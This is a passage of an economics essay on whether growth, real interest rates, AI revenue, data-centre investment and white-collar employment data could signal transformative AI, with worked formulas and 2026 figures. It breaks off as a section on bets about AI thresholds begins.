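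Christiano's view is also compatible with economic growth in 2026, because a slow takeoff gives less warning than its name suggests. In the model where AI output triples every year, total output could grow by about 3% in 2026 and still double in 2031. If AI output grew tenfold a year, total output could grow by about 4% in 2026 and double in 2028. Growth statistics therefore rule out a slow takeoff that is well advanced, but not one that is about to start.

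Many forecasters expect AI's abilities to keep outpacing its effects on the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey published in March 2026, asked economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with the usual medium-term forecast of 2%.

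The longer growth stays ordinary after AGI's supposed arrival, the stronger the evidence that AGI has not arrived. Alexander estimates a 25% chance that AI will do half of knowledge work within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance within ten. Suppose growth after AGI stays ordinary only until AI does half of knowledge work, and growth without AGI is certain to be ordinary. An observer who gave a 10% chance that AGI arrived three years ago should then lower it to about 8% if growth has been ordinary since. If the supposed arrival was ten years ago, the same 10% should fall to about 5%.

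AI could also transform a few industries while economic growth stayed ordinary. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, observes that another doubling of farm productivity would barely register in GDP, because agriculture is now such a small part of rich economies. The post about regulation raises the question of which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not. The number of typists would have shown it, as would the share of letters that managers typed themselves. A similar statistic for AI could be the share of finished work that no person had checked. In Infante's example, that share would jump from zero to 100% once accuracy reached 98%, while the firm's costs continued to fall gradually.

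## Do interest rates, AI revenue and investment give earlier warning?

Interest rates, spending on data centres and AI revenue could all change before growth statistics, which measure what the economy has already produced. Lenders and companies have to act on what they expect, and customers may start paying for AI long before it changes national output.

### Why riches and disaster should both raise interest rates

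Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct by then has even less. In both cases people lend less, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting expected inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using this to forecast transformative AI. Their starting point is a standard formula:

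real interest rate = impatience + aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending the same amount later, and a risk of extinction increases it. Aversion to uneven consumption is how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living to a poor present and a rich future. In their example, impatience is 1% and aversion is 1, so expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 15% gives 16%.

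These figures assume that investors are certain about growth. Suppose instead that they see some chance of growth averaging 15% over the next ten years, and otherwise expect 2%. In the boom they would end up about four times as rich, so extra savings would be worth little to them, and they save mainly with the ordinary future in mind. With the same impatience and aversion, the ten-year rate would be:

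| Chance of a decade of 15% growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 16% |

A 20% chance of extinction within the decade, with ordinary growth otherwise, would give an interest rate of 5.3%. Interest rates should therefore rise very sharply once most investors are convinced that transformative AI is close. But if investors gave it only a 10% chance, rates would rise by less than one percentage point, and many other things could cause a rise that small.

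Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, if 15% growth were certain, the real rate would be about 9% rather than 16%.

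Changes in growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the movement in real rates. Chow and colleagues argue that a shock as big as transformative AI would outweigh all other influences on rates. That is plausible, but it extrapolates a long way. Their main analysis excluded cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, whereas a boom with 15% growth would be a change of 13 points.

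The evidence on disaster comes from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings show that people invest less when they expect to die young, but not that enough people fear extinction from AI to move a country's interest rates.

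### What bond yields show in December 2026

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post in January 2023. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was then about 1.6%. By 2 December 2026 it was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

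Most analysts attribute only part of the 1.3-point rise to AI. If AI had caused all of it, the example in the table would imply that investors now saw about a 17% chance of a decade of 15% growth. Some of AI's effect on yields comes from companies' borrowing rather than from expected growth. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had already issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, twice as much as in all of 2025. Lenders demand a higher yield to absorb so much new debt, whatever they think of AI. The US government was also borrowing about $1.9 trillion, and markets expected central banks to raise rates.

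The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth. They considered inflation and government deficits more important. In *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, Vizer (2026) calculates that the ten-year yield rose by 0.90 points over the past year, all of it in the real yield. In the example, a fifth of that rise, 0.18 points, could mean that investors see a 2% to 3% chance of the 15% boom, or equally that they are sure growth will be 0.18 points faster. Only the first has anything to do with transformative AI, and we can't tell which is true from the yield.

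If AI had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have fallen when AI shares fell in early November. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that yields barely moved and blamed government debt for their high level. In October, however, yields had dropped sharply as AI shares fell, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). This is weak evidence that AI had been holding yields up, because nervous investors often buy government bonds when shares fall for any reason.

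Comparing yields on short and long loans is more informative. In early December the ordinary two-year yield was 4.86% and the ten-year yield was 5.07%, which implies an average of about 5.1% for years three to ten. Investors who expected growth to take off around 2030 should demand a much higher yield for those later years than for the next two. These yields include expected inflation, so an expected fall in inflation could hide part of the gap, but it is unlikely to hide a gap of several percentage points. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three models in which expected short-term rates account for much of the year's rise in yields. MarketWatch's explanation was that investors feared the Federal Reserve would raise short-term rates to slow inflation. Rate increases made for that reason tend to reduce growth in the short run.

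### Could the bond market miss it?

Low interest rates count against transformative AI only if investors who expect it would push rates up. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the original post, argues that these investors cannot get rich from their belief. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) The investors' money would be tied up until they were either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly mattered. They might spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move national interest rates.

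An investor can profit earlier, though, by betting against long-term bonds, because the bet pays off when other investors change their minds about AI. If ten-year real yields went from 3% to 10%, a ten-year bond that paid everything at maturity would lose nearly half its price. But the other investors may not be convinced until it is too late to enjoy the money. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. If so, even investors who are well informed about next year's inflation could be badly informed about AI.

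Rates might also stay low even if everyone expected transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model has growth rising from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. The formula above leaves out risk, and Chow and colleagues show how risk can reverse the result. For example, workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more and so push rates down, however fast the economy is growing.

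New goods could also weaken the link. If growth mostly gives people things they could not buy before, as in Trammell's example of the string quartet, an extra dollar may stay valuable even to people who are much richer, so they would keep saving for the future. This objection does not affect the argument that rates would rise if people expected a disaster. But transformative AI could plausibly leave rates unchanged in several ways, so a yield of 2.91% is only modest evidence that such AI is far off.

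### Share prices are harder to read

Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices because disaster would make shares worthless, while prosperity could move them either way. A share is worth its future profits, discounted at the interest rate that investors could earn elsewhere. If profits grow steadily at the same rate as the economy, and the company pays them all out,

share price = yearly profit / (real interest rate − growth)

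With impatience of 1% and aversion of 1, the interest rate is always one percentage point above growth, so a share costs 100 times yearly profit whether growth is 2% or 15%. If aversion is 2 instead, raising growth from 2% to 15% raises the interest rate from 5% to 31% and lowers the share price from 33 times yearly profit to only about 6 times. In that case, faster growth alone would make the average share cheaper.

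AI companies could still do much better than the average, but only if they kept the profits. Competitors might undercut them, or a government might take them over. The public may also be unable to buy shares in the company that builds transformative AI. This last problem shrank when Anthropic went public in November 2026, though OpenAI remains private.

AI share prices respond to a lot of news that provides little evidence about transformative AI. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12%. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the falls to a report of weak sales at OpenAI and a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive. Anthropic's shares hardly moved and were still 45% above their offer price.

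### What customers pay for

Revenue depends on customers repeatedly deciding that AI is worth the price. AI companies usually announce it as a run rate, which is the revenue from a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year. The table combines Forlini's figures for OpenAI with figures from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

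| Measure | Latest | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue for the quarter | $17 billion (July to September 2026) | $11.6 billion the quarter before; $1.4 billion a year before |
| Anthropic, run rate | about $81 billion (end of October) | reportedly $65 billion (end of July) |
| OpenAI, run rate | reportedly about $50 billion (end of November) | about the same two months before; $13 billion in August 2025 |

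A company's run rate can be far higher than the revenue it has earned. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, about two-fifths of its October run rate. OpenAI declined to say how it calculates its run rate.

Adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of customers switching between them. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. It has since reached about $131 billion, a rise of 25% in roughly three months. That is still very fast, but it is about half the monthly pace of those eight months.

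You and Bye had suggested in August that the year's acceleration might be temporary, because coding agents had become good enough for many programmers to start paying for them at about the same time. Slower growth in the autumn fits this explanation, although some of OpenAI's customers may have moved to Google rather than stopped buying AI. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this extrapolation, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast, to argue that either the growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy.

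How much revenue should we expect if AI did a given share of all paid work? A rough estimate is

AI revenue = total wages × share of the work that AI does × AI's price as a fraction of the wage

Wages and salaries in the United States come to roughly $13 trillion a year, which gives:

| Share of US paid work done by AI | At the full wage | At a tenth of the wage | At a hundredth of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
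| 1% | $130 billion | $13 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 10% | $1.3 trillion | $130 billion | $13 billion |
| 50% | $6.5 trillion | $650 billion | $65 billion |
| 90% | $11.7 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $117 billion |

The two companies' combined run rate of $131 billion is about 1% of the American wage bill. That is consistent with AI doing 1% of the work at human wages, 10% at a tenth of the price, or nearly all of it at a hundredth. The last is false, since Americans still do nearly all of their jobs, but revenue alone would not rule it out. The revenue also comes from the whole world and includes personal chatbot subscriptions, so American employers are spending less than $131 billion on AI labour from the two companies.

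Price matters so much because competition pushes it towards the cost of running the models. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue compared with the quarter before. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. If prices fell faster, revenue could level off even as AI took over more work, just as spending on documents shrank in the earlier example of a boom that did not show up in the growth rate. A revenue threshold therefore needs a second figure, such as the price of a standard piece of work or the number of hours AI saves.

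Selling below cost could cause the opposite error, making AI look more valuable than it is. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, only slightly more than its revenue, so subsidies can't explain most of its sales. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, so its revenue is weaker evidence of what customers would pay if prices covered all its costs.

AI revenue would not reflect a powerful system that a company kept for its own research, or much of the value of models that people download and run.

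### What companies spend before the customers arrive

Companies have to order chips and secure electricity well before they can sell the AI that will use them. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. For 2026, Fortune reports that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total could reach about $740 billion, roughly 80% more than in 2025.

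The news agency Xinhua reported that Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% coming from data centres. Much of the four companies' spending also appears in this revenue, so adding the two would count many of the same chips twice.

These sums are large enough to affect national growth directly. The increase from $410 billion to $740 billion is about 1% of America's roughly $32 trillion GDP. But some of the data centres are abroad, and statisticians subtract imported equipment from GDP because other countries produced it. If three-quarters of the $330 billion increase is spent in the United States and half of that goes on imports, the remaining $124 billion would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth, a little under a fifth of the 2.2% recorded over the past year. The estimate of a third that PYMNTS reported covers a wider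 range of AI-related activity.

Only an *increase* in spending adds to growth. If the four companies again spent $740 billion in 2027, their direct contribution to growth would be zero, even though they would be building data centres at a record pace. If their spending fell back to $410 billion, the drop would take 0.4 percentage points off growth under the same assumptions.

Investment is prone to false alarms because building data centres raises output even if the AI they run is less useful than expected. A forecaster who saw growth rise from 2% to 3% during a building boom would need to subtract the boom's contribution before attributing any of the rise to AI making people more productive.

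Investment is better evidence of what companies expect. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to pay $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, a third more than its current revenue run rate, so the company is counting on much higher revenue. It may be right, but a company can also overspend because it fears losing to a rival. Even if the expectations are right, a very large AI business would justify these commitments without a second industrial revolution.

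A fall in investment would not show that AI had stalled either. If algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, companies could keep improving their models for some time without spending more on computers.

### The earliest sign is the easiest to misread

Interest rates could give the longest warning, because anyone who buys a 30-year bond today has to think about the 2050s. Investment comes next, because data centres take a few years to plan and build. Revenue moves last, although it can still rise long before AI makes up a noticeable share of national output.

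The order is reversed when it comes to reliability:

| Indicator | How early it moves | How easily it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates | First, possibly decades ahead | Most easily: deficits and central banks move them, and AI could leave them low |
| Investment | Second, usually a few years ahead | Easily: it measures the hopes of a few companies |
| AI revenue | Third, as customers adopt AI | Least easily: customers have to pay, but falling prices can hide growing use |

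This ranking applies to changes of the size seen so far. A rise in the ten-year real yield to 7.5%, the level that implied an even chance of a boom in the earlier example, would be more striking than another doubling of data-centre spending, because lenders with no stake in AI would have to change their minds. A forecaster would still have to rule out a government debt crisis as the cause, which can't be done with the Stanford tracker's method.

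## What can professional employment tell us?

Employment depends on what employers have already done with AI, unlike bond yields and data-centre orders, which depend on what people expect from it. Forecasters watch jobs in software, law, accounting, customer service and similar fields most closely, because today's AI works mainly with text, code and numbers. If AI is replacing people, these jobs should start to disappear before total unemployment rises.

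Unemployment would react late because the office industries employ fewer people than their output suggests. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* treats finance, insurance, information, professional services and business services as the core of the white-collar economy. These industries produce more than 40% of American GDP with about 20% of the workforce, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). If they cut 5% of their jobs, total employment would fall by only 1%, and some of those workers would retire or find other work.

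Even a large loss of white-collar jobs could look modest in the national unemployment rate. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports scenarios from Anthropic in which up to a fifth of these jobs could disappear in four years. A fifth of the roughly 32 million white-collar jobs is about 6.4 million. If everyone who lost one kept looking for work and none found any, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 7.8%, still below its 2009 peak of 10%.

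### More output per worker can mean more jobs or fewer

Suppose AI doubles what each worker in an occupation produces, and competition then halves the price. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. When the price halves, they buy 2^elasticity times as much. Each worker produces twice as much, so

employment after / employment before = 2^elasticity / 2

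| Elasticity of demand | Change in output sold | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

Tax returns might be close to the first row, since few people would buy more than one even if the price fell. Custom software might be closer to the last, because many small firms want it but can't afford it. These are guesses, and the size of the productivity gain is also uncertain, as METR's trials of software developers showed.

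Employment can fall even when demand is elastic, if firms keep part of the savings. If each worker produces twice as much but firms cut prices by only 25%, then with an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 54% more and employment falls by 23%.

The formula also stops working as AI takes over nearly all of a job. An elasticity of 1.5 and a hundredfold gain in productivity would imply ten times as many workers producing a thousand times as much, but customers would run out of uses for the product long before that. Employment in an occupation could grow for years as AI improves and then shrink, so a rise in the number of programmers would be poor evidence that AI can't program.

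### Hiring falls first

Firms can shrink without dismissing anyone. If 15 of a firm's 100 employees leave in a year and it replaces only half of them, it loses 7 or 8 jobs. The people who miss out are mostly new to the labour market. Everyone now aged 22 to 25 will have left that age group in four years, so a lasting 20% cut in the number of people starting work in an occupation would eventually reduce the number of workers that age in the occupation by about 20%. The cut would hardly affect people in their forties who already have jobs.

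In the best-known study of AI and employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found this kind of pattern in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models and divided the ranking into five groups.

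Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of mass displacement.

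The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs.

The study also used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. A one-standard-deviation increase in the automation measure was associated with a fall of about 10% in employment at ages 22 to 25, compared with less than 1% at ages 41 to 49. General economic weakness would not obviously produce this pattern.

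The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13%, and a later version reported 16%. Those figures are not directly comparable with the newest one, 19%, because they adjusted for changes at each firm and the newest does not. Measured the same way throughout, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. They present their results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of AI's effect.

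### Do other data show the same thing?

The gap is much smaller in a nationally representative survey. In the American Community Survey, young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed group than in the least exposed from 2022 to 2024, with a 95% interval from 5.5 points slower to 1.1 points faster. The comparable gap in the ADP data is 13.2 points. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. Within professional, information and financial services, they nearly match, at 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in ADP. The result therefore looks fairly solid for these white-collar industries, but applying the 19% to the whole economy would be a mistake.

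The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each kind of job. According to the Chicago Fed working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Lab's 2025 findings showed that the mix was broadly stable across levels of AI exposure. This finding and the ADP study's can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among the young workers in those two groups removes at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which would hardly change the overall mix.

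Danish data pose a more serious challenge to the AI explanation. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were the cause, adopters should have cut hiring more. But this test can miss some effects. For example, a translation agency that never uses AI may stop hiring because its customers now translate with AI themselves. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the young workers most exposed to AI did worst in the states that use Claude most, with employment down about 19%. This suggests AI played a part, but those states may differ in other ways.

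Wages are also puzzling, because weaker demand for workers should normally reduce their pay. The Chicago Fed paper cites research showing that wages in highly exposed sectors have not fallen, and the ADP study found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. But pay data for an occupation leave out people who failed to get into it, so accountants' salaries could stay the same while more accounting graduates end up working in shops. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, follows new graduates by the subject they studied. Among those with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

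### 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, looks at white-collar workers of all ages. Irwin and Brown (2026) give its main figures in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have 33.4 million if white-collar employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to people "not being hired in the first place".

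The 700,000 is an estimate of a change that took place, but the 1.5 million depends on what would otherwise have happened. If the earlier trend had been half a percentage point a year steeper, the expected number of jobs in 2026 would be about 3.5% higher, adding nearly 1.2 million to the shortfall. Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, uses the 2015–2019 trend and estimates a shortfall of about 3 million in the five core industries. Choosing a different baseline and group of industries could therefore double the estimated shortfall.

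The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole shortfall. Employment in the five core industries peaked in November 2022, as Axios reported, and had fallen by 1.9% by early 2026. ChatGPT came out on the last day of November 2022, so something else must have started the decline. Output in these industries kept growing, so a simple collapse in demand is unlikely to explain the job losses. But output would also have kept growing if firms had been shedding surplus staff or moving work abroad.

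The report's data on job advertisements come closer to testing AI's effect on employment. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. But the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the decline.

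### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

Each rival explanation implies a pattern that the AI explanation does not, so economists can test them against each other. The table gives the results from the ADP study. A gap in points is the difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed groups, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the data show |
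|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | The gap shrinks after allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to rates | It hardly changes: 17.9 points before, 17.8 after |
| Over-hiring in the pandemic | The gap stops growing once exposed jobs return to their old relative level | It grew by about 17 more points |
| Tax rules for software | The gap disappears outside technology | It is similar without computer occupations and slightly smaller without technology firms |
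| Offshoring and remote work | No gap in jobs that people have to do on site | The gap appears there too |
| Weaker graduates, or fewer jobs for them | The gap shrinks after allowing for education | It halves, to about 9 points |

The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Construction and other jobs that depend heavily on borrowing tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the comparison group more. In an earlier reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accepted that rates affect total employment but not that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. But the test's measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss a software start-up that stopped hiring because raising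 money from investors had become expensive.

The over-hiring explanation has more support in the data. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30 by June 2026. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the boom. Over-hiring can explain the other 17 only if firms overcorrected for more than three years. But the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT appeared. It averaged about 5.4 points a year before November 2022 and 4.7 afterwards, so extending the earlier trend, without knowing about AI, would have predicted a larger fall than the one that occurred.

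The tax explanation is that, from 2022, American firms could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. Before the change, a firm with $1 million in sales that spent all of it on developers had no taxable profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed 21% tax on $900,000, or $189,000, despite having made no profit. This was a good reason to hire fewer programmers, but not fewer customer service agents. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, but the gap for young workers kept growing over the following year.

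Offshoring is harder to rule out. The ADP study found the same pattern among bank tellers, receptionists and others whose jobs are hard to do remotely, so moving work abroad can't be the whole explanation. But that doesn't rule out offshoring for programmers, whose work is among the easiest to move. A better test would compare hiring at the American and foreign offices of the same companies. AI should slow hiring in both, while offshoring should slow it in America and raise it abroad.

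Remote work could also hurt beginners without offshoring, because new staff learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. In June, Axios (2026) described two new papers that blamed remote work for young people's difficulties. In one of them, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work, using ADP data, and found that the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings instead.

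Adjusting for education changes the results the most, and it is also the hardest adjustment to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or if employers needed fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment gives a better estimate. But AI may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. After adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work, the gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval from a gap of about 19 points to a gain of 3. The data are therefore compatible with AI having a large effect on young workers or none.

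### The latest figures

The national figures show little sign of trouble. Those in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December.

| Measure | November 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.5% a year earlier |
| Unemployment rate, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.4% | 2.9% a year earlier |
| Change in payroll jobs over the month | −6,000 | Average of +67,000 over the previous 12 months |
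| Professional and business services jobs | Little changed over the month | |
| Financial jobs | −5,000 over the month | Down 129,000 since May 2025 |
| People working or looking for work | 170.5 million | 171.5 million a year earlier |

Unemployment fell in November even though slightly fewer people had jobs than a year earlier, because about a million people left the labour force. In Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), the economist Carl Weinberg called the November jobs report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it, though others were alarmed. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker explained that with almost no net immigration, 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

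Some of the people who left the labor force may have given up looking for work, which would hide job losses. But if all had stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would still have been only about 4.6%. The low unemployment rate for graduates aged 25 and over also makes widespread layoffs of professionals unlikely. It doesn't rule out the ADP result, because most of the affected workers are under 25.

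The bureau publishes a count of software developers in its annual figures (about 1.7 million in 2024) but not in its monthly release. The most direct evidence on recent hiring comes from payroll data. The first version of the ADP study reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025. The newest version still includes software development among the fields where young people's employment has declined substantially.

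### Errors, revisions and late data

A monthly loss of 6,000 jobs is statistically indistinguishable from no change, or from a gain of tens of thousands, because the bureau surveys a sample of employers and the margin of error on the monthly change is more than 100,000 jobs. The bureau also revises its figures as late replies come in. In December it lowered September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000.

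Larger corrections come once a year, when the bureau checks its estimates against tax records. In 2024 a preliminary correction removed 818,000 jobs from the figure for March of that year. More than 500,000 of these were in professional roles, according to Korn Ferry's *More Evidence of a ‘White-Collar Recession’*. That is more than two-thirds of the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. A forecaster should therefore wait for the annual correction before declaring a threshold crossed.

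The employer survey also counts jobs by industry, not by occupation. A programmer at a bank counts as a finance worker, and a law firm's receptionist counts under professional services. The government surveys households to find out what work people do, but these samples are too small to give precise estimates for a single occupation. If a survey reached 60,000 workers and 1% of them were developers, it would include only 600 developers. Chance could then move the estimated number of developers by 8% in either direction, and a change between two separate surveys would need to exceed about 11% to be distinguishable from chance. The margins of error would be much wider for developers in a single age group.

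The bureau's most detailed occupational survey is larger, but it pools answers from three years, so a sudden change in the kinds of workers that firms employ shows up gradually. The list of occupations also becomes outdated. Coyle and Poquiz point out that people who build or run AI systems often combine skills from several traditional occupations, so they are hard to identify. If firms replaced 100 analysts with 60 people who supervise AI agents, the recorded number of analysts could fall by 100 or by 40, depending on whether the firms still called the new staff "analysts".

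Private payroll data are available sooner and have much larger samples, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) can track employment by age and AI exposure every month. But its data cover only ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. If young people were finding work at start-ups instead, the ADP figures would show a fall in their employment even if just as many had jobs overall.

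### How large a fall would point to AI?

White-collar employment has fallen by about 0.6% a year since April 2023. Any of the rival explanations could produce a decline that slow. A fall of 10% within two years, or about 3.2 million jobs, would be much harder to explain without AI if output in the same industries and employment in the rest of the economy kept growing.

That condition matters because an ordinary recession can cut professional employment by almost as much. Employment in professional and business services fell by roughly 9% in the recession that began at the end of 2007, but output and other jobs fell too. When the condition is met, the other explanations are also unlikely to account for a loss of 3.2 million jobs. The annual correction that removed 500,000 professional jobs was only about a sixth of that size. Over-hiring is unlikely to leave so many surplus staff when white-collar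 employment is already 4.5% below its pre-pandemic path. Offshoring that many jobs would require foreign companies to hire enough people to be easily noticed, since India's entire technology industry employs only about six million.

A fall in employment in a single occupation should have to meet a higher threshold. Employment in computer services fell by roughly a sixth after the dot-com crash of 2000, and AI was not the cause. A 30% fall in the number of software developers while companies were producing more software than ever would be far more convincing, especially if it included experienced people. Evidence that firms had moved from hiring fewer beginners to dismissing staff in their forties would also count for more than the gap for 22-year-olds widening by another few percentage points.

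Even then, the fall would show only that AI was having a large effect on jobs, not that it could do most of them. If demand has an elasticity of 0.5 and prices fall in line with costs, a 23% rise in output per worker is enough to cut employment by 10%. Software that makes an accountant 23% more productive is far less capable than AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs. This is a problem for any bet that uses job losses as a sign of AGI.

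Employment figures also might not reveal the arrival of very capable AI. The Chicago Fed paper asked economists and other experts to imagine that by 2030 AI surpassed all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, at no greater cost than people. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs over more than two decades. The experts disagreed more about how such AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so even if people agreed on AI's abilities, they would not know what job figures to expect.

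Output per worker is less ambiguous than employment. In the example where AI doubles productivity, employment could fall by 29% or rise by 41%, but output per worker doubles in both cases. Statisticians would need to measure it separately for small groups of similar jobs, using counts such as audits completed or insurance claims settled, and check that quality had not dropped.

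## Which thresholds have people staked money or contracts on?

Anyone who bets on AI's arrival has to choose a statistic, a threshold and a deadline that an opponent will accept. The terms of such bets therefore show which indicators people on opposite sides of the debate could agree on. The stakes give some idea of how confident they were, through the break-even probability:

break-even probability = own stake / (own stake + opponent's stake)

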